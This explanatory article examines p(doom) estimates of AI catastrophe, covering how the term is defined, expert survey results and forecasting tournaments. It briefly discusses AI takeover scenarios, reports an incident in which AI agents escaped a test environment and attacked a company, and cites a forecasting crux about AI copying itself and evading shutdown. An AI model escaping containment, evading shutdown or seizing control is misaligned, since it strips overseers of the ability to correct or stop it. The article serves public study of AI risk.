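# Probability estimates of AI catastrophe and the claim that alignment lags behind capabilities

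## What does a probability of doom measure?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of how likely it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, for instance because AI systems hold power that people can never take back. AI researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies give widely different estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) begins by contrasting one computer scientist who puts the figure at 99% with another who considers it effectively zero.

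Part of that gap is a real disagreement about AI. Another part arises because people answer different questions under the same name.

### The basic terms

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do and how well it can do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the tasks or functions that a system can perform in specific conditions. The term doesn't cover what the system tends to do, so a chatbot that could explain how to break into a bank's network, but refuses to, still has that capability.

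Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The humans may be the developers, the users, a community or society as a whole. In most discussions of catastrophe, alignment means only getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. People also use the word for the research that aims at this. Capabilities and alignment need not improve together. A system that pursues the wrong goal gets better at pursuing it as it becomes more capable.

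Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though almost everyone defines it a little differently. Bengio and colleagues require a system to equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Field asked 111 AI experts about systems that beat the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, avoided the term and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that could not wire a house would fail this definition but could still satisfy Field's. The "chance of catastrophe if we get AGI" therefore depends on which definition the speaker is using.

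Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The usual argument for expecting it to follow AGI is that AGI could do AI research, and so speed up the development of still better AI. Researchers disagree about whether this would happen and how fast.

In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive control against human wishes. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent and severe loss of control over its future, with or without deaths. A takeover would cause disempowerment, but so might what Bengio and colleagues call a "passive loss of control", in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control themselves.

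### Where the term came from

The expression "p(doom)" seems to date from 2009, when Tim Tyler, a programmer from Boston, used it in a comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. L'Express, a Canadian newspaper, credits him with it, following a 2023 New York Times article. Tyler was not writing about AI in particular. He thought prophecies of the end of the world had a terrible record, and he wondered why people kept overestimating p(doom). He suggested that perhaps sounding the alarm let them play the hero, or that doom sold well.

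According to L'Express, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term. It remained shorthand among LessWrong readers and some AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, began to warn the public about AI. Economists then started using the term. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats the number as an input to models of growth. In September 2026, after Anthropic researchers spoke publicly about AI killing everyone within a decade, Axios explained the shorthand to general readers in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

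### Degrees of belief

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes that something will happen. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* compares it with a bet on a match. Someone can give team A a 20% chance of winning even if the two teams have never met. She should then be willing to bet against A, risking $4 to gain $1. If her estimate is right, over five such bets she can expect to win $1 four times, lose $4 once, and break even.

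She has no frequency to work from in that case, and nobody has one for human extinction, because it has never happened. Someone could look instead at how often other species die out, or at past causes of mass death. AISafety.info accepts that this produces base rates but warns against relying on them. Extinction forecasts also differ from sports bets in that nobody would be left to check them if extinction happened. A bettor can look back over a season and check whether the teams she put at 20% won about a fifth of their matches.

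There is no standard way to calculate a probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes each estimate as one person's judgement about how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard alignment is, how well governments will cope and how things could go wrong. Axios quotes Hinton as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

The case for using numbers is that ordinary words are even less clear. "I'm optimistic" may mean a risk below 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another. AISafety.info gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist when asked about her p(doom). When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15%. A rough number at least lets the listener see how large a disagreement is.

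Two misreadings of P(doom) are common. Speakers usually mean the probability that catastrophe happens, but the term can sound like the probability that it is already inevitable, as one commenter on the LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* notes. Readers can also confuse an estimate based only on the speaker's own reasoning with one adjusted for the views of well-informed people who disagree, and the same person can have both.

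### What a bare number leaves open

"My p(doom) is 10%" leaves out the outcome, the date, the condition and the cause.

Extinction is the clearest example of doom, but many people also count disempowerment, and some count the collapse of civilisation. Some forecasting questions use the death of a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, which the species would survive. In one question, Grace and colleagues asked about long-run effects that were "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and left respondents to decide what else counted.

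The technical phrase "existential catastrophe" covers some futures that few people would call doom. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Under such a definition, a future in which people live comfortably but can never leave the solar system might qualify. For this reason, a participant in the LessWrong discussion *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* insists that "x-risk" (existential risk), "doom" and "extinction" have different meanings. Ordinary usage may well be narrower than technical usage. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal Effective Altruism Forum poll with only 21 respondents, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom.

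A reader of Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) invented a conversation to show how the term can mislead. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that disempowerment is very likely. Bob thinks she means that AI will kill everyone, finds that strange, and says his own is 5%. He puts the chance of disempowerment at about 95%, but considers it an acceptable tradeoff for having AI. Their forecasts of disempowerment are nearly the same, yet Alice leaves believing that they differ by a factor of eighteen, and they never discuss their actual disagreement about whether the tradeoff is acceptable.

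A probability of doom also depends on the period it covers. King separates the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years from the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any time. Because a longer period includes the shorter one, a consistent person's estimate cannot fall as the deadline moves later. Grace and colleagues asked one group about extinction or disempowerment with no deadline, and asked another group the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

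The condition is easier to miss. A conditional estimate assumes that something else happens first, such as someone building superintelligence. An unconditional estimate also has to allow for the chance that this never happens. If catastrophe can come only through superintelligence, the two are related as follows:

P(doom) = P(superintelligence) × P(doom given superintelligence)

The unconditional number can therefore never exceed the conditional one, and it can be much smaller. Someone who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and equally sure that nobody will manage to build it, has a conditional estimate near 100% and an unconditional one near zero. A single survey may contain both kinds. When Grace and colleagues asked how good or bad the effects of high-level machine intelligence would be, they told respondents to assume that it will exist at some point. Their separate questions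 about extinction and disempowerment did not include this instruction.

An estimate of doom also depends on what people are expected to do about the risk. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* complains that people state the number as if it were a constant of nature, when it might be far lower under effective global regulation than if nobody does anything. Two people may agree about how dangerous an unrestrained race to build superintelligence would be, but one may give half the other's figure because she expects governments to step in. For that reason, some people state their estimate "given no slowdown".

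Some people count only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI. Others include human misuse, such as a group using AI to design a biological weapon, and still others count any catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "future AI advances" as the cause and others about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Every catastrophe that fits the narrower wording also fits the broader one, so a consistent person cannot give the narrower event a higher probability. King writes that many people use the term more broadly, for risks such as nuclear war and climate change, which is closer to how Tyler used it in 2009.

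King advises describing the exact event instead. People who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone within ten years may mainly disagree about whether today's language models can lead to AGI. If the question assumes superintelligence, their answers will depend mostly on how hard they think it would be to align.

### One set of beliefs, four numbers

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Ana thinks there is a 40% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2036 and an 80% chance by 2100. If someone does, she puts the chance of an AI takeover at 20%, and the chance that a takeover ends in human extinction at 50%. For simplicity, suppose that a takeover and any extinction would follow soon after superintelligence arrives, that the danger is the same whenever it arrives, and that Ana sees no other way for AI to cause either outcome.

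| What the interviewer asks Ana | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2036? | 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.50 | 4% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.50 | 8% |
| Will AI take over by 2100? | 0.80 × 0.20 | 16% |
| Will AI take over, if someone builds superintelligence? | 0.20 | 20% |

Ana could honestly give any of these figures as her p(doom), and the largest is five times the smallest. A second invented person, Ben, says his p(doom) is 10%, meaning the chance of a takeover if someone builds superintelligence. He sounds more worried than Ana if she gives her 4% figure, but her answer to the question he was answering is 20%, twice his.

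Changes in an estimate over time are just as easy to misread. Suppose Ana sees a year of fast progress and raises her probability of superintelligence by 2036 to 60%. Her probability of extinction by 2036 rises from 4% to 6%. A newspaper could truthfully report that her p(doom) has gone up by half, even though her view of how dangerous superintelligence would be has not changed.

### Mean and median

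The median and the mean are the two usual ways to summarize many people's answers to the same question, and they can give very different results. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 20%. If the most worried person had said 20% instead of 80%, the mean would drop to 8% and the median would still be 5%.

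Answers about AI catastrophe tend to have this lopsided shape because a probability cannot go below zero. When the median answer is 5%, no answer can be more than five points below it, but a few can be 80 or 90 points above it and pull the mean up. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the broadest question about extinction or disempowerment had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Neither the median nor the mean is the correct figure. The median doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are. In the invented group, it would still be 5% if the two most worried members both answered 99%. The mean does take those answers into account, but a small minority can raise it to a level that hardly anyone in the group believes.

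## What do surveys of AI researchers find?

Since 2016, the typical respondent in the largest surveys of AI researchers has put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5% or 10%. The average answer ranges from 9% to about 20%, depending on the year and the wording of the question.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom conducted an earlier poll of AI experts in 2012 and 2013. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reports that the experts put the chance of superhuman AI turning out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. This figure isn't comparable with the later ones because "bad" includes many outcomes much less severe than catastrophe.

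Most of the later figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to the project's page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the four rounds had 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents. The questions have changed little, so ESPAI is the only large survey series that can show whether researchers' opinions are changing.

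### The rounds of 2016, 2022 and 2023

In 2016 and 2022 the survey went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Respondents in 2016 estimated how likely high-level machine intelligence was to have each of five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median probabilities of 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to 80% because medians for separate outcomes don't have to sum to 100%.

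The 2022 round also asked about extinction directly. Some respondents gave a probability for "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Others saw the same sentence with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. In 2023 AI Impacts added a third version, which was the first one with a deadline of 100 years. Grace and colleagues report these results:

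| Cause and deadline in the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 149 answers, median 5%, mean 15.7% | 1,321 answers, median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 162 answers, median 10%, mean 20.5% | 661 answers, median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | – | 655 answers, median 5%, mean 14.4% |

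Each question has far fewer answers than the survey had respondents because each person received only some of the questions. The 10% median from 2022, for example, is based on 162 people's answers. The 2023 survey was far bigger because AI Impacts wrote to authors from six leading venues instead of two. To check whether this brought in researchers with different opinions and changed the results, Grace and colleagues looked at the NeurIPS and ICML authors separately and found that they answered much like everyone else.

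In both years, respondents gave a higher probability to the narrower event, human loss of control, than to the broader event that includes it, which is logically inconsistent. No individual was inconsistent, since nobody saw more than one version of the question. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar opinions, and the 2023 gap is too large to be likely due to chance. A similar effect is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more probable than the general one that contains it. Mentioning loss of control may have made the catastrophe easier to picture.

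The deadline, by contrast, lowered the mean by less than two points. Either the respondents who feared a catastrophe mostly expected it within a century, or many paid little attention to the deadline.

The 2023 round contains a larger discrepancy. Nearly everyone also answered the older question about the five long-run effects, and their mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was only 9%, though the median was again 5%. That question was conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing, and "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment. Unless respondents expected catastrophe from weaker AI, their answers should have been at least as high as on the direct questions, where the means ranged from 14% to 19%. The format may explain part of the difference, because the older question made respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, including good ones, whereas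 the direct questions asked only for the probability of the catastrophe.

Whether AI researchers appear to have become less worried also depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the mean on the main extinction question barely changed, rising by half a percentage point.

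Respondents also differed widely. On the question about long-run effects, Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about one in ten gave it at least 25%, and 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome. It would therefore be wrong to call the median of 5% a consensus.

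### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives a detailed account in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

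On the main question, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. In *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the Czech technology site SMARTmania gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for 1,489 answers, as if they were all answers to one question. According to Portfolio, the 1,489 answers combine three versions of the question and have a mean of 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

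In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the writer Richard Hanania discusses a chart of the December 2024 answers. A quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or below, and another quarter put it at 25% or above, including some at 100%. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a little too strong, since most of these researchers put the risk above 1%. But the difference between 1% and 25% is large enough to matter for almost any decision about AI.

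Researchers may have become more worried between 2023 and 2024, as the median estimate doubled from 5% to 10%. The comparison looks fair because Portfolio's Hungarian version of the main question closely matches the 2023 wording. In both, future AI development is the cause, and extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment is the result.

A change of mind among a fairly small part of the group would be enough to double the median. People who type in a probability tend to choose round numbers such as 5, 10 or 20, so the median of a large group usually jumps from one round number to the next. It moves from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 10% or more passes one half. In 2023 that share was already between 41% and 51%, depending on the version, and in 2024 it was 51% for the three versions together.

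The means give a better idea of the size of the change. On the main question, the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The average across the three 2023 versions, weighted by the number of answers, was about 16.6%, compared with 18.2% in 2024. If the 2024 answers were as scattered as those of 2023, and about half of the 1,489 respondents received the main version, as in 2023, then chance differences in who was sampled would typically move the difference between the two main-question means by about one percentage point. The actual difference of about two points is some evidence of a small rise, but the response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, which could have changed the mix of people who answered.

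Other answers moved in different directions. Researchers' estimate of when high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of being feasible moved up from 2047 to 2042. Portfolio also reports that the share who would feel most optimistic with much slower AI progress grew from 5% to 9%. But slightly fewer respondents than in 2023 expressed serious concern about AI spreading false information or being used to manipulate public opinion. In 2024, a third of respondents preferred faster progress than the current pace, and another third preferred slower progress.

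All of these answers predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Respondents gave them about nineteen months before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania describes that incident alongside the survey. The results appeared in September 2026, amid public warnings by AI researchers and executives, but respondents could not have been reacting to those events.

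AI Impacts has said that its sample probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journals from which it takes names. This gap has probably grown, and it is hard to know whether it raises or lowers the estimates. In 2023, respondents in industry and in universities both gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, but "industry" includes many researchers who have never worked on the most advanced systems.

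### Do the questions lead people towards extinction?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them are written from the perspective of people who already believe in an existential risk. On this view, asking for the probability that AI causes extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. A researcher who had never taken the possibility seriously might write 5% only because the question seemed to require a number above zero.

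Grace answered this and other criticisms in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods. She points out that the survey has four questions about outcomes of this kind (the question on long-run effects and three versions of the extinction question), that each respondent answers two of them, and that the answers are similar. This is a good reply to the claim that one unlucky phrase produced the result. It doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because all four questions mention human extinction, so comparing them can't show how people would answer if the survey hadn't brought it up. The medians are close, but the means of 9% and 19% in the 2023 round show that wording still matters a good deal.

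An open question, which lets people raise their own concerns, is a better test of Dietterich's objection. University College London researchers asked one in a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. This strongly suggests that most AI researchers don't worry about extinction from day to day. It doesn't refute the ESPAI figures, though, because the 3% is a share of people, while the 5% or 10% is a probability. A researcher might think AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still name false information as her main concern, because it is already doing harm and she knows how to work on it.

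The ESPAI survey lists eleven possible problems with AI and asks how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. In 2024 the figure was 83%, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents ranked many of the other problems above this one, which is the scenario behind most discussion of AI catastrophe. It could still be a serious risk despite its low ranking, and 46% is a large share of respondents.

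A harder problem is that estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues acknowledge an experiment outside ESPAI in which Karger and other forecasting researchers asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. When the question included examples of the odds of other very unlikely events, the graduates' estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. Someone thinking about everyday probabilities may consider 1% very small, and only realise how large it is for the death of everyone after seeing the odds of other rare events.

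Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers might be subject to the same effect, but expect it to be weaker in people with quantitative training. They also note that respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave higher probabilities, with a median of 9% instead of 5%, and infer that more examples of rare events would be unlikely to lower respondents' answers drastically. This is weak support, since people may think a lot about the dangers of AI because they are already worried, as Grace and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper. The simplest way to settle this would be to give half of the next ESPAI sample a list of rare events and their odds before they answer.

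Some respondents also seem to have answered in a hurry. The 2023 survey took a median of about 16 minutes and covered topics from robots folding laundry to human extinction. 196 respondents mistakenly gave lower probabilities for later deadlines, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers. But this kind of mistake can be detected only when a person answers about several dates, so the check can't identify careless answers to the extinction question.

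Survey respondents gave very different dates when asked nearly the same question in two ways. In 2023, they gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and an even chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so most of that gap of nearly seventy years shouldn't exist. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. In the 2024 round, the gap was still 56 years.

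### Who answers, and who does not

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take the survey, and in 2024 about 90% did not. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) points out that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the dangers of AI, so they may never have opened the survey, and they would probably have given lower estimates.

Nonresponse could substantially change the mean estimate. In 2023, the people who answered the main question gave a mean of 16.2%. If the 85% who did not respond would have given a mean of 5%, the mean for everyone would be 0.15 × 16.2% + 0.85 × 5%, or about 6.7%. If they would have given the same mean as the respondents, it would remain at 16.2%. The response rate alone is not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

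Grace and colleagues took steps to avoid overrepresenting people who worry about AI. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress. However, the emails also linked to earlier rounds and named some of the organisers, so a curious recipient could guess that the survey would ask about extinction. The researchers offered every participant $50 or an equivalent reward, because a pilot had found that payment brought in more replies, and AI Impacts sent at least four reminders. The 15% response rate is also fairly normal for a survey of this size. A review of 199 surveys, which Grace and colleagues cite, suggests that about 10% is typical when more than 20,000 people are invited.

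AI Impacts also used public information to compare random samples of 369 responders and 589 non-responders by gender, region, career stage, citations and type of employer. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. It found that most of the characteristics it compared made little difference to respondents' views on when high-level machine intelligence would arrive or how it would turn out.

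That result is only moderately reassuring. It means that having too few industry researchers or highly cited ones probably did not distort the averages much. But if employer and citations barely predict a researcher's opinion about AI, then comparing employers and citations can't show whether researchers with a particular opinion were less likely to respond.

The more useful check is how much respondents had already thought about the subject. Only 10% said that they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. That share should have been much higher if the survey had mainly attracted activists and people who work on AI risk. Skipped questions were not a serious problem either, since on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. This evidence rules out a sample made up mostly of people who were already convinced, but a milder bias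 is still possible, because somewhat worried researchers may have been somewhat more willing to take a 15-minute survey about the future of AI.

Surveys of groups that clearly selected themselves suggest how strong the effect of self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the 2023 ESPAI figure. Self-selection may not account for the whole difference, because the survey took place more than two years later and adapted the ESPAI question by offering ranges to choose from and adding the word "unimpeded". Still, it seems very unlikely that a random sample of Harvard students and staff would have given a mean of about 50%.

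Estimates from people who lead work on AI safety fall between those of that audience and those of the ESPAI respondents. In February 2026, organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the attendees, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The median is two and a half times that of the 2024 ESPAI round, even though the summit's question set a deadline and the main ESPAI question did not. One explanation is that these people know the arguments best. Another is that people who find the arguments convincing are the ones who choose to work on AI safety. Both are probably true to some extent, and the survey can't show how much each contributes.

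Small press polls are even harder to compare with ESPAI. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest answers came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, who put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group refused to give an estimate because too little is known. A survey that reports only numbers can easily overlook this third group, since people who give no estimate don't affect the average.

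In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 9.7% of them expected an extremely negative long-term effect on humanity, and 48.5% expected a fairly good or very good one. The 9.7% is the share of researchers who expect an extremely bad outcome, whereas the similar 10% median in the 2024 ESPAI round is a probability estimate. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance, and expects things to go well otherwise, would most likely be among the 48.5%.

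## Why do superforecasters and AI experts give different numbers?

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about politics over a year or two. In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert's probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the median superforecaster's. Later studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, suggest that ignorance of the arguments explains little of the gap. Different expectations about how quickly the world changes and how well people respond to danger explain more, as does the way researchers choose their experts.

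### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Because the tournament covered forecasts of risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, many of the experts did not work on AI.

Participants in the tournament first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then worked in mixed teams. Finally, they read another mixed team's arguments before making their last forecasts. The institute offered money for accuracy and rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

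*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, but the difference was much larger for AI. Most of the gap on AI already appears in the forecasts of catastrophe, where the experts' median is more than five times the superforecasters'. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill people on a vast scale, and less about whether anyone would survive if it did.

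Neither group persuaded the other much in months of discussion, and some readers blamed the tournament. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had not encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that he did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to explain to sceptics why he thought people were underrating AI.

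### Which group was better at predicting AI progress?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI, and in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* the organisers compare the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
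|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI reached it in 2025.

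Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Superforecasters also gave a lower forecast than experts for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, but the actual amount was far below both forecasts. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them more wrong about AI and less wrong about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than if they had assumed nothing would change.

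The results don't show who is right about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their forecasts of long-run risk. The four AI questions also measure closely related progress in the same kind of system, so they should count as fewer than four independent tests.

Superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress are relevant to part of the dispute. A superforecaster who gave a low figure because dangerous AI seemed unlikely to arrive before 2100 should probably raise it after seeing AI win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad ten years earlier than forecast. Another may have given the same figure because killing every human is very hard, and faster progress in mathematics is only weak evidence against that.

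### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

Rosenberg and colleagues designed a second study to answer the complaint that people in the tournament had not understood each other. The study took place in April and May 2023 and was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The organisers recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected each of them to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned group. Because the organisers picked both groups for their opinions, the gap between them isn't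 a measure of how far superforecasters and AI experts differ in general. The study was better suited to finding out what might close such a gap.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, both groups could describe the opposing arguments well.

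Both groups' forecasts hardly moved. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their figures, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. So the sceptics' arguments had less effect than the five-point fall suggests.

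The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept either the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count. The groups came closer on the less extreme question of whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, but their medians were still 32% and 1%.

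### What would change their minds?

The organisers and participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. They collected about 250 ideas. For the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their probability of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The table shows the medians for five events that could happen by 2030. For comparison, the groups' starting figures for existential catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

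| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
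| Two major powers officially declare war and remain at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The median tournament superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as informative, because a consistent person's current estimate is the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose a concerned participant at 25% thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening and would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate must rise to 29.7%, since 0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%. By the study's measure, she would learn about 5% as much from this question as from finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For at least half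 of the concerned group, the best available question was at least about that informative.

The same arithmetic limits the sceptics even more. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The METR question would narrow the gap between the groups more than any other question. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, it would reduce the difference from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average. Most of this reduction would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates slightly if METR had not found these abilities by the end of 2030. If METR did find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

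For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people whose judgement it trusted would change their minds. Relying on them may be reasonable, since a respected colleague's change of mind could mean that important new evidence has appeared. But the median sceptic would not revise their estimate at all if leading alignment researchers became much less worried, so further work on alignment theory could reassure the concerned group without affecting the sceptics.

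### The groups agree more about the distant future

Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. They disagreed far more about what would follow. The median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

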